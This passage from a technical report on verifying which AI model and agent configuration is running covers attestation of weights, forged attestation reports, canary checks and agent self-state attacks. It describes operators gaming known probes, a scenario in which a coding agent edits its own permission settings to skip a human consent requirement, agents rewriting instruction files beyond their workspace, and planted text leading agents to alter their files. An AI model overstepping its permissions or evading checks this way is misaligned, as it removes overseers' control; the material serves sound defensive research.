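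The rules for releasing keys need regular updates. If the company retires an inference program because of a security flaw but leaves its measurement on the approved list, an attacker can start the old program, obtain the key and exploit the flaw to copy the weights. Secure Boot has the same weakness when it accepts an old signed bootloader with a flaw. The service must also refuse to release keys to machines with debugging enabled.

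The approved program has full access to the weights, so someone has to review it too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that every party be able to read the program's source code and, ideally, rebuild it and get an identical file. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a reference design for running private models on customers' servers, lists dangers that remain after a correct release. They include vulnerable inference code, an application that logs users' data, and a dishonest administrator of the key service.

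### Weight Custody Manifests

The company's rules for releasing a key might exist only as settings in one cloud account, where an outsider can't inspect them. Weight Custody Manifests, an open draft format, put the rules in a signed file that identifies the weights. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, published in September 2026, explains the format using the example of a provider whose model runs on a customer's own machines. The model's builder and the custodian who operates the key service both sign the manifest. It lists the approved measurements of the inference software and the hardware evidence that the key service must receive.

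The service sends a single-use nonce, checks the evidence, and encrypts the key for the machine that supplied the evidence. The service itself must store the identity of the approved manifest. Otherwise an attacker could write a manifest with looser rules, sign it with their own keys, and present it with the request.

In the article's test run, the service released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for one that was not on the list. Both requests used synthetic evidence, the key was a placeholder, and the run involved no model weights. The software also passed 91 of the project's own test cases, but the portable ones don't cover the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. The run shows that the rule works as written, but not that real weights would stay secret on real hardware.

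The format also requires the inference program to renew its permission at set intervals. If renewal fails, the program must stop serving and erase its key. This limits how long a machine can keep serving after the company withdraws approval, provided the program complies. According to the article, a status change in a Python program doesn't prove that the key has been erased from memory.

### Measuring the whole agent

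For an agent, the weights are only one of the parts that determine a result. Omega measures these parts in layers:

1. The main processor measures a small monitor at launch.
2. The monitor measures the firmware and the platform software, and stops the start-up if either differs from its reference value.
3. The platform software checks the GPU.
4. When someone first uses an agent, Omega measures its code, the model, its rules and its adapters, which are small add-on files that adjust the weights. It keeps the hashes in protected memory.
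5. After each task, it measures the user's input, the user's rules and the result, and returns a report that combines them with the stored hashes and the user's nonce.

A user of the coding agent could therefore check which model, adapters and code Omega used for a particular change to the repository. Omega hashes the large, stable parts only once, so it doesn't have to read a hundred gigabytes of weights for every task. Many agents share one confidential virtual machine and run at lower privilege than the software that measures them. Giving each agent its own machine would be slow, since one took about 18 seconds to start in the researchers' tests.

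Omega runs on AMD processors and H100 GPUs. It also protects an agent's long-term memory from a host that replaces it with an older encrypted copy, an attack that encryption alone doesn't prevent. Each entry has a counter value that can only go up, so Omega can detect when the host restores old ones.

Omega assumes that a component keeps behaving as it did when measured, so it doesn't defend against an attacker who takes over approved agent code while it runs. It also doesn't cover physical attacks or attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing.

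### Tying an outcome to a quote

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* applies the same idea to an ordinary TPM. An agent's activity log can contain a false outcome even if the server is in an approved state. The proposed method therefore puts a hash of the logged outcome and the verifier's nonce into the TPM's quote, alongside the PCR values. One of the PCRs contains a measurement of the model. A small experiment tried four cases:

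| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Approved state and fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different model measurement in the PCR | Contested |
| An old quote sent in reply to a new nonce | Expired |
| A false outcome presented with a genuine quote | Rejected |

All four came out as intended, but the experiment put a labelled hash into the PCR as a stand-in for the model measurement and never hashed a model file. It shows that the verifier detects a different hash, but not that swapping the model on a working server would produce one. The TPM was also emulated in software, and the activity record was synthetic.

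If the model chooses its words partly at random, a verifier cannot confirm the outcome just by running the model again, because a second run may give a different answer. The quote shows that someone paired this outcome with this state of the server, but the verifier still has to trust the measured software to have reported what the model produced. Reproducing an answer would require a record of the random number generator's state and exactly the same numerical software, since GPUs can add numbers in different orders and get slightly different results.

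### What the protection costs

Encrypting data between the main processor and the GPU takes time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared a server's performance with protection on and off. The server had Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs.

| Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One GPU with patched software | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
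| Eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
| One GPU with standard, unpatched software | 34–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The large losses come from the way the inference software sends work to the GPU. Every command costs about 12 microseconds more with protection on, because it travels through an encrypted channel. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which should add

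185 × 12 = 2,220 microseconds, or about 2.2 milliseconds.

The measured step's time rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Combining many commands into one removes most of the added time. In other tests, standard software also made the GPU wait for each new piece of text to reach the main processor, and a patch fixed that.

With several GPUs, the traffic between them is encrypted too, and no patch avoids the resulting slowdown. On eight GPUs, the slowdown was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) and about 1% for answers of 2,048. A coding agent that makes many brief tool calls may therefore lose more speed than the 3% in the table.

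Loading the weights is also slower. In one test, data reached the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without. At those rates, loading a hundred gigabytes would take about 29 seconds instead of 2, but this happens only when the server starts. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long it takes to run attestation or start the confidential virtual machine, but both should matter little for a server that runs for weeks. Based on their figures, speed isn't a strong reason for the company to leave the protection off, as long as someone configures the software properly.

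### How a valid-looking report can be false

A verifier recognises a genuine report by its signature. An attacker who obtains the signing key can sign a report containing any measurements they like, including the ones the verifier expects. Such a report will pass the verifier's checks of the signature, nonce, reference values and certificate chain.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* (October 2025) that this can happen on current servers. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines whose official status was fully up to date, and could then sign false TDX reports for software running without any protection. They also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in another computer, and ran the workload outside the protected environment. On AMD's newest generation, they extracted a program's secret signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine.

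The attack requires physical access to the server. Earlier work put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from parts that hobbyists can buy second-hand, so price is no longer a barrier for anyone who can open the server.

SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks outside what their products are meant to withstand. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that an update can't change the memory encryption in its current processors. Some services have responded by checking that a server is in a secure cloud datacentre, or by accepting only specific processors known to be in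 safe places.

The vendors' position is consistent with their design, which assumes that whoever houses the server doesn't tamper with the hardware. But the same hosting company usually houses the server and runs the hypervisor, and Asad and colleagues acknowledge that the design trusts the company with the hardware but not with the hypervisor. This makes sense against an intruder in the company's systems or a dishonest administrator who never enters the building, but it offers little protection if the company as a whole is dishonest.

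### Attacks and fixes from 2026

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) describes a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. An attacker who controls the host's software and firmware can extract the secret from which the chip derives all its signing keys.

AMD ties each key to a firmware version so that someone who breaks old firmware can't sign reports as if they were running the new version. But an attacker who has the underlying secret can calculate the key for any version. Requiring the latest firmware then doesn't help the company, because a forged report can name that version.

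Shen and Qin reported the two parts of their attack to AMD in January and April 2026, and AMD issued a security notice. Asad and colleagues note that AMD has patched the flaw that the attack starts from. But a patch can't replace a secret that someone has already extracted, because the secret is fused into the chip. The safest response is to refuse reports from Milan processors. A verifier can recognise these processors by their certificates, since AMD uses a different intermediate key for each processor family.

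A genuine report can also mislead if an attacker changes the machine without changing what the processor measures. Shen and Qin cite a 2025 attack called BadAML, which exploits configuration tables that the host passes to the virtual machine at start-up. The launch digest doesn't cover these tables, and a malicious host could use them to run its own code in the virtual machine's kernel. Two attacks from 2026, Fabricked and StackWarp, undermine the isolation of AMD's confidential virtual machines in other ways.

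AMD has responded to many such flaws by updating its firmware and microcode, the low-level code inside the processor, and raising the version numbers in the reports. The updates help only if verifiers raise the minimum version they accept. Newer reports also list which protections were active when the virtual machine started and which are active now, so a verifier doesn't have to infer them from the version number. To counter some physical attacks, AMD's firmware now checks for a form of memory tampering at start-up and includes the result in the report, but a later attack called Battering RAM gets around checks made only at start-up.

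### Who could forge a report

Of the four sources of change, these attacks matter least for mistakes and updates. Forging a report is deliberate, so attestation will still reveal the wrong inference program if an administrator installs it by mistake. The agent is also unlikely to forge a report, because it runs inside the virtual machine and can't normally reach the host's firmware or hardware. It can still rewrite its own files after the measurement without forging a report.

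TEE.fail requires physical access, which an outside attacker seldom has, so the risk from outsiders is small. The software attacks are more serious because they require control of the host, which an intruder may gain by taking over the hosting company's management systems. The company can reduce this risk by choosing newer processors and promptly raising its minimum firmware version.

The attacks matter most when the suspect is the operator or the hosting company. The hosting company has both software control and physical access on a rented server, and the operator has both on a server it owns. With less than $1,000 in equipment, that operator could show a customer a convincing report for a model it isn't running. A customer who has reason to doubt the operator should ask it to run the agent in another firm's datacentre and should verify that the processor is there. The operator would then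 need that firm's help, or a software flaw, to forge the report.

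## Testing behaviour with canary checks

A customer who suspects that an operator could forge attestation reports can still examine the system's answers. If the customer saved some answers in March, they can send the same prompts in June and compare the results. The operator doesn't have to supply evidence or know about the test.

### Four kinds of canary

Miners used to take canaries underground because poisonous gas affected the birds before it affected people. Computer engineers have borrowed the word for several warning devices, and only some of them test for change.

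| Kind | What it is | What sets it off | Does it test for change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canary | A known value next to a program's control data in memory | Input that overruns its space and overwrites the value | Yes, but only in that value |
| Decoy file | A file that nobody has a good reason to open | Someone opening it | No, it detects intruders |
| Canary release | A new version that serves a small share of users | More errors than in the old version | No, the operator made the change and wants to know if it does harm |
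| Canary check | Prompts with recorded answers | Answers that differ from the record | Yes, in the system's behaviour |

Canary releases are the easiest to confuse with canary checks, since both involve comparing the behaviour of two versions. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for engineers who run large services, gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail. The old version handles the other 95%, so engineers can compare the two under the same conditions. Google warns against comparing a service before and after a full replacement, because other things may have changed in between.

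A canary check usually has to compare answers recorded in March, say, with answers given in June, because the March system is no longer running. This is riskier than comparing two running systems, since a difference could come from a new model or just from a heavier load on the server. A company with its own server can reduce the problem by keeping a copy of the March system on a spare machine and sending both systems the same prompts.

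### What a test of behaviour adds

A hash covers one file, but a change to the agent program, system prompt, chat template, inference program or GPU can also alter the coding agent's answer to a user. A canary check can detect such changes only if its test prompt passes through the same components as a user's prompt.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows why the route matters. In March and April 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent had become worse. The company found three causes:

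- It had lowered the default setting for how long the model thinks.
- A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour.
- A new line in the system prompt limited the length of answers.

None of these affected the API, the interface through which other programs call the model directly, so a customer who sent test prompts to it would have found nothing wrong. Even a customer who tested through the agent would have missed the bug unless some of the prompts resumed an old session. The line in the system prompt had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests later revealed a 3% drop in performance.

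Canary checks also work on a remote model whose operator supplies no evidence about it. Some operators attach a label to each answer that is supposed to identify the configuration behind it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) reports a test of OpenAI's version of this label, in which one fixed prompt was sent 69,600 times over two months, divided among six model names. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different labels, and no label appeared on more than 18.8% of a model's answers. This was true even of names that include a date and supposedly refer to a fixed version. A customer can't use a label that changes this often to tell whether the model has changed.

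### From a prompt to a verdict

The security team can build a canary check in four steps:

1. Choose test prompts, called probes, with answers that a program can easily compare. A few should resemble real work, such as fixing a small bug.
2. Send each probe to the approved system many times, and record every answer along with the settings.
3. Send the same probes at regular intervals with the same settings.
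4. Compare the new collection of answers with the old one.

A canary check needs more than one answer per probe, because the model's choice of words is partly random. Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness, but small numerical differences remain, partly because a GPU processes several users' requests together. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, sent simple questions to 165 models three times each at temperature zero. About 10% of the questions got more than one answer from the same provider, so a check that required identical answers would often raise false alarms.

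To check whether the model has changed, the team should compare how often it gives each answer. Suppose the team asks for a random number between 1 and 10, and the model answers 7 in nine out of ten tries in March but only three out of ten in June. A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. It mixes the 20 answers together, divides them into two groups of ten in every possible way, and counts the divisions in which one group has at least six more 7s than the other. Here 3,652 of the 184,756 divisions qualify, so if the model had not changed, a difference this large would occur about 2% of the time. With larger collections, a program tries a few thousand random divisions instead of all of them.

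### One-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ from model to model. When Bruckner asked for a number between 1 and 100, GPT-4o mostly chose 42, 37 or 57, while Qwen3-Max chose 42 all 30 times. The study used ten such questions, including a random city and a coin flip, in four languages, and Bruckner sent each of the 40 resulting probes to most models 30 times.

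To compare two sets of answers, Bruckner used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if every answer is equally common in both sets and 1 if the sets have no answers in common. For a typical probe, two halves of one model's answers differed by 0.075, and answers from two different models differed by 0.489. A customer can accept a model as the right one if the average difference from the recorded answers is below some threshold. At one threshold, the test wrongly rejects the right model as often as it wrongly accepts another, and this shared rate measures how good the test is:

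| Probes used | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 7.3% |

A check with 16 probes and 15 answers to each takes 240 requests and costs a few cents at most. That is good value for a customer who wants to know once whether a reseller is supplying the advertised model. It is less suitable for routine monitoring, because a daily check with an error rate of 7.3% would raise about 27 false alarms a year. The error rates also come from comparing different models, which is easier than detecting a small change to one model.

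Bruckner left out models that always reason before they answer, because their final word comes from a different process. Many coding agents use such models. In 10 of 34 comparisons of the same model at two providers, the answers differed enough to suggest two separate models, though the cause might be as ordinary as one provider serving a quantized copy.

### Tracking log-probabilities

Before a model outputs a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The answer contains only the chosen token, but some inference programs can also return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, known as log-probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap check that sends the single letter "x", asks for one token and saves the log-probabilities.

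These values vary a little from one request to the next, so the method averages each token's value over several requests. It then calculates the average difference between the two periods:

`S = (|a1 - b1| + |a2 - b2| + ... + |an - bn|) / n`

Here a1 is the first token's average in March, b1 is its average in June, and n is the number of tokens. Suppose three tokens had averages of −0.50, −1.20 and −2.90 in March and −0.52, −1.19 and −3.20 in June. The absolute differences are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.30, so S is 0.11. A permutation test then shows whether 0.11 exceeds the usual variation.

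To measure sensitivity, the researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open models. They retrained some on 1 to 512 examples, and deleted weights or added random noise in others. Their method, log-probability tracking, reliably detected the deletion of 0.1% of a model's weights and could detect a single step of ordinary retraining. An older method that compares longer answers needed half the weights to be missing.

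The check was worse at detecting changes made with LoRA, a common way to retrain a model through small add-on files. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step. The check also examines only the first token, so it can miss a change that makes answers end sooner.

One request an hour costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. This low cost let Chauvin and colleagues monitor 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a model) for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, which users might expect to stay the same. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details.

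Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log-probabilities. The company in the example runs its own inference program and can choose one that returns log-probabilities, so this method suits the coding server well.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

Customers who receive only text can get similar sensitivity by choosing prompts carefully. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice.

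A model gives each token a score, and the temperature T determines how strongly the scores affect the choice. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to e^(z/T). Two tied tokens are equally likely at any temperature. Suppose a small update to the model raises one of the scores by 0.01:

| Temperature | Probability of the favoured token |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25% |
| 0.001 | More than 99.99% |

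At a temperature of 1, noticing the difference would take a huge number of answers. Near zero, a few requests are enough, because the model switches from giving two answers to giving one. With an ordinary prompt, low temperature makes a small update harder to detect, because one token is so far ahead that the update doesn't change the answer.

A program finds border inputs by sending random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get more than one answer. Exact ties between the top tokens should almost never happen in theory, but rounding and numerical noise make them fairly common. About three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints had at least one border input among the first one or two thousand prompts. The program then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, and every later check collects three new answers to each.

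These 15 short requests, sent every hour, cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Log-probability tracking costs $0.14 a year for one request an hour, so the price per request is roughly the same. Accuracy here means the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, and guessing would give 50%. Border inputs reached 90% across all the changes tested and 87% for a single step of retraining. The best competing text-only method reached 88% but cost $67 a year.

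In a field test, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

The output for a border input depends on tiny numerical differences, so a new GPU driver might also change it. The security team would probably have to find new border inputs after many approved updates.

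### The Stability Monitor experiment

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, used the same prompts for every model, so they didn't have to search for special ones. Their system, Stability Monitor, collects 800 answers of a few tokens each at every check. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar answers get similar lists. The system then calculates the energy distance for each prompt:

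`energy distance = 2 × (average distance between old and new answers) - (average distance among old answers) - (average distance among new answers)`

If nothing has changed, old and new answers are about as far from each other as answers within each set, and the energy distance is close to zero. The system adds up the energy distances for all prompts and applies a permutation test. It also accumulates evidence across checks, so a series of slightly unusual results can raise an alarm even if none would alone.

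In March 2026 the researchers reported how the system handled five kinds of change. They ran a model on their own machine, set the monitor to check it every hour, and then changed one thing without notifying the monitor.

| Change | Example | Checks until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 1 |
| Inference program | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
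| Quantization | 16-bit to 8-bit weights | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

The monitor raised only one alarm for each change, then adopted the new behaviour as its baseline. It took 18 hours and 14,400 requests to detect the small temperature change. A hash of the settings file would have caught it at the first check, but a remote customer can't hash the provider's settings file, so 18 hours may be the soonest they can detect such a change.

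The researchers also monitored several providers of one model, Kimi K2, in November 2025. Their checks raised no alarms at the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, but nearly every check raised an alarm at another provider, DeepInfra. A customer can infer from the constant alarms that the service is unstable, but would find it hard to notice an important change among them. In December the monitor reported a change at a third provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

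### How many probes are enough

The number of probes a check needs depends on how many prompts the change affects. If each probe has a 10% chance of showing the change, the chance that at least one of 20 probes shows it is

1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88, or 88%.

With 44 probes, the chance of detecting the change is 99%, assuming the probes are independent. Twenty nearly identical arithmetic questions might all miss a change that affects only code, so the team should use varied probes.

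Rare changes are much harder to catch. If a change affects 1 prompt in 10,000, then 100 random probes have only about a 1% chance of catching it:

1 − 0.9999^100 = 0.01

The team would need about 30,000 probes for a 95% chance of catching the change. An attacker can make the change show up even less often by tying it to a hidden trigger, like the one Su and colleagues put in a chat template. Hashing the template is a far more practical way to catch that than sending random prompts.

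Frequent checks also raise false alarms. A year has 8,760 hours, so an hourly check with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives

8,760 × 0.001 = 8.76,

or about nine false alarms a year. If the team runs five separate tests every hour, each with that rate, it can expect about 44. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, faced this problem because they tested many features of a model's writing, such as its emotional tone and range of vocabulary. One of their remedies was the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With five tests, each one would have to meet a limit of 0.02%, which makes small changes harder to detect.

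Another remedy is to raise an alarm only if a difference lasts. If the team waits for two failed checks in a row, false alarms should almost disappear, provided the two failures are independent, but a busy afternoon could affect both checks. The border-input study counted a change only if it lasted at least four days, which is reasonable for research but slow for a company whose agent can edit code. Still, Google warns that staff may ignore or switch off a check that is too noisy, so a slightly slower check may protect the company better.

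### The same model with different settings

Some methods deliberately ignore changes that the security team would want to know about. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for customers who buy access to a model through a reseller. An honest reseller may add its own system prompt or use a different temperature, so the test is meant not to treat these changes as evidence of the wrong model.

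Their probes are questions about obscure numerical facts that a model can only just recall. On these questions, a model often repeats its own wrong answer, while other models give different ones. They first question the genuine model again to measure how often its answers change, which was 1.3% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They then flag a reseller if its answers differ from the genuine model's significantly more often than this normal variation could explain. One reseller's version of Sonnet differed on 13.4% of the questions and failed, while another's differed on 5.4% and passed.

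The test caught all 155 substitutions of a cheaper or similarly priced model, and it accepted the genuine model in all 16 trials. It also raised no false alarms in another 30 trials of the genuine model with various system prompts, temperatures and added documents, while a method that compares whole answers raised 29. A single check of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model tested, cost about $0.67. The test flagged seven of 28 endpoints at six resellers.

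For the company in the example, most of those 29 alarms would have been useful, because the security team wants to know if someone changes the system prompt or the temperature. Fang and colleagues' test would probably miss both changes. The team would learn more from running both kinds of test. If the answers to obscure questions stay the same while a more sensitive test fails, the model probably hasn't changed, and the team should look first at the settings and software.

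### Why some probes stay private

An operator who knows the probes can cheat. The simplest way is to send them to the approved model and everything else to a cheaper one. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a subtler method, in which the operator adjusts a changed system until it gives the old answers to the known probes. They conclude that no set of probes can catch an operator who has prepared for it. Stack canaries have a similar weakness, since an attacker who knows the secret value can restore it after overwriting it.

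Public probes are still useful because other people can repeat the test and customers of the same provider can compare results. These probes also work well for detecting mistakes and updates, because in those cases nobody is trying to cheat the test. The team should keep a second set private for cases where the operator might be dishonest, and should replace those probes regularly, because the operator sees each one as soon as the team sends it.

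Replacing probes takes planning because each new probe needs a recorded answer from the approved system, which may no longer exist in June. The team can solve this by recording answers to 600 private probes in March and using 50 new ones each month for a year. It should also keep a small fixed set of probes to compare results over a long period.

Private probes should look like ordinary requests. A probe consisting only of the letter "x" is cheap but easy to recognise. Fang and colleagues used an inexpensive model to reword their questions, and the test still caught every substitution they tried. Bruckner also suggests rewording but hasn't tested whether it changes the pattern of answers. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend sending probes from different accounts and locations and at different times.

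The agent on the coding server could spoil the test without intending to cheat. If it saves a note about a probe in its memory file, it may answer from the note next time. The team can avoid this by running each probe with a fixed copy of the memory file and discarding the copy afterwards. The check then can't detect a bad instruction in the real memory file, so the team should also run a few probes with a copy of the current file.

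### Changes that routine checks missed

A well-resourced company can overlook a change in its own models for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published that September, describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September:

- **Wrong servers.** From 5 August, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change on 29 August sent more requests the wrong way, and in the worst hour, two days later, the figure was 16%.
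- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting on 25 August sometimes made unlikely tokens probable, so an English answer could contain Thai or Chinese characters.
- **A compiler fault.** New code triggered a hidden fault in the program that prepares the model for Google's AI chips. The model sometimes lost its most probable next token, but only with certain numbers of requests in a batch. The fault could also come and go depending on whether debugging tools were on.

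All three came from the software and settings around the models, so a hash of the weights would have matched throughout. Attesting the software might not have helped either, because Anthropic's own engineers had made the changes and would presumably have approved the new measurements.

Anthropic tested its systems with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by engineers, and it released new versions to small canary groups first. But the evaluations didn't detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and still completes the task. A benchmark that checks only the final answer can miss such mistakes. The company also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

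The wrong-server fault shows how hard it is to catch a change that affects only some requests. When the fault affected 0.8% of requests, 100 independent probes had about a 55% chance of sending at least one to a wrong server. If a wrong server gave a noticeably different answer a tenth of the time, the chance of noticing anything would have been about 8%. When the fault affected 16% of requests, 20 independent probes had a 97% chance of reaching a wrong server. But probes from a single user would not have been independent, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server. About 30% of Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message go to the wrong servers, while others noticed nothing. A team that tests a large service should therefore start many separate sessions, preferably from several accounts.

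In response, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and planned to run them continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a test for unexpected characters before each release. The company still asked users to report bad answers, since their reports had helped it find the faults.

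## Agents that can change their own files

Anthropic's engineers made the changes that the company's tests missed. On the coding server, the agent can also change files. It edits its memory file as part of its job, and it can edit any other file its account has write access to.

An agent's self-state consists of the instructions, memory and configuration files that it later reads and acts on. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) counts a file as self-state if changing it can influence the agent's future decisions, its use of tools or what it remembers.

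| Kind | What it covers | On the coding server |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The agent's role, rules of behaviour, assumptions about the user, guidance on tools | System prompt, tool descriptions |
| Memory | Lasting facts, logs of single sessions, notes on one topic | Memory file |
| Configuration | Settings in force while the agent runs, and its schedule of recurring tasks | Permission settings, sampling settings |

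The security team has to find out what the agent program reads, because file names are a poor guide to what belongs on this list. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes agents at Northeastern University whose browser stopped working after a restart because some libraries had vanished. The agents installed the libraries and wrote a start-up script to prevent it from happening again. Nobody had planned that script, so an earlier record of approved files wouldn't have included it. On the coding server, even a page of advice for contributors in the code repository is self-state if the agent reads it before each task, and the agent's job is to edit that repository.

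### One day on the coding server

Suppose the server restarts at 06:00 and passes every check. At noon the agent is working on a bug whose fix belongs in a second repository. The permission settings require a person's consent to edit that repository, and nobody responds to the request. Someone has mistakenly left the settings folder writable, so the agent adds the second repository to the list of places it may edit. It also writes in its memory file that it may edit both repositories.

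The new settings have no effect for six hours, because the agent program reads the file only when it starts. At 18:00 an administrator restarts the server for maintenance. The agent program loads the edited settings, and from then on the agent can change the second repository without asking anyone.

| Check | 06:30 | 12:30 | 18:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM quote covering firmware to kernel | Pass | Pass | Pass |
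| IMA log, with a rule for reading the settings | Pass | Pass, if no program has read the edited file | Fail |
| Hash of the settings file on the disk | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Hash of the memory file | No reference value | No reference value | No reference value |
| Canary check | Pass | Pass | Fail only if a probe needs consent |

All of these results are correct. The kernel is the approved one all day, so the quote passes, and a disk key sealed to the same measurements would be released at 18:00 as usual. At 12:30 the IMA log shows that the agent program loaded the approved settings. Hashing the file on the disk gives the earliest warning, which leaves more than five hours to repair the file before it does any harm.

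The canary check will probably pass even in the evening, because its probes are ordinary tasks, such as fixing a small bug, that don't involve the second repository. A canary check is also less reliable if the agent recognises it, because the agent may then behave differently than it does at work.

### The check-to-use gap

The hash check at 06:30 was correct, but the agent program next used the settings at 18:00. The check-to-use gap is the time between checking something and using it, during which it can change. Here it lasted eleven and a half hours. Programmers call this problem "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU.

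Checks can also miss a change that is made and undone between them. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) gives the example of a sensor that a verifier checks once a day or once per billing cycle. Someone can alter the sensor's software, let it report false readings for most of that time, and restore the approved software before the next check.

On the coding server, this could happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose a colleague notices the odd settings at 19:00 and restores the approved file but doesn't restart the agent program. A nightly hash check at 02:00 will pass because it examines the file on disk, although the program is still running with the settings it loaded into memory at 18:00.

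Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found the same underlying fault in several areas that researchers usually study separately. A system checks an authorisation once and then trusts it forever, whether the thing checked is a file, a web page, a tool's description or a permission. Rashidi describes a flaw in Claude Code before version 1.0.111, which could run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project.

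Some agents load edits to their files without a restart. According to Bau Lab, OpenClaw inserts two of the agent's instruction files, `AGENTS.md` and `TOOLS.md`, into the prompt at every turn. The agent can edit both, so a change to either can take effect within seconds. A check at start-up is therefore weak evidence of which instructions the agent is following an hour later.

### A harmless edit in 26 of 26 workspaces

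An agent may rewrite its own instructions even if nobody attacks it and no task calls for it. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes a program that lets language models play puzzle games whose rules they have to work out. Each agent's workspace contained a copy of an instruction file. In one series of runs with a GPT model, the agents in all 26 workspaces shortened that file from 14,844 bytes to about 14,092 by deleting articles and other small words, presumably to save space in the model's input.

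Twice the rewriting also shortened the master copy of the instructions, which was outside the workspace. Wu then restored it. No rule had forbidden any of this, and Wu doesn't count it as a breach of the experiment's integrity, but recommends assuming that an agent may change anything it can write to.

A hash check would have raised an alarm in all 26 workspaces, and it would have raised the same alarm if an agent had deleted the word "not" from a safety rule.

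Wu also reports that good results hid a change the agents had made. The planning tool supplied to them crashed every time they used it, so they wrote their own replacements. Their scores stayed high through five sets of runs, and none of the integrity checks failed. A canary check that looks only at the final answer would also have missed the change. Wu's project now tests each tool directly.

Unrequested changes of this kind may depend on small details of wording. Rashidi cites a benchmark of 500 harmless tasks that measures how often agents do more than the task requires. When the researchers removed a prompt sentence that stated what Claude Code was authorised to do, its rate of such overreach rose from 0% to 17.1%. An edit that shortens the system prompt could remove a sentence like this.

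### When harmful and ordinary edits look alike

Chen and colleagues investigated how well an operating system can protect self-state from an attacker who has no access to the machine and can only place text where the agent will read it, such as in a document, web page or message. They assumed that this text misleads the agent, because others had already studied this, and examined what the misled agent could do to its own files using its own account and permissions. They also assumed that the kernel, monitoring tools and backup system, which ran under other accounts, were sound.

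This setting is difficult because the agent is allowed to write to the files under attack. Suppose a detector receives only the account, the file, the type of operation and details such as the size of the change. If π(x) stands for everything the detector receives about an operation x, then some pairs of edits satisfy

`π(harmful edit) = π(ordinary edit)`

and the detector has to give both the same verdict. On the coding server, the note "the tests need Python 3.12" and the note "skip the tests" could both be short additions by the agent's account to the same memory file.

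The researchers ran a simplified version of OpenClaw on Linux and collected two sets of runs:

- **55 attack runs.** In 35 of them, planted text led the model to make a harmful change that lasted. In the other 20, the researchers made the harmful change directly under the agent's account, so these runs don't show that planted text could have caused it.
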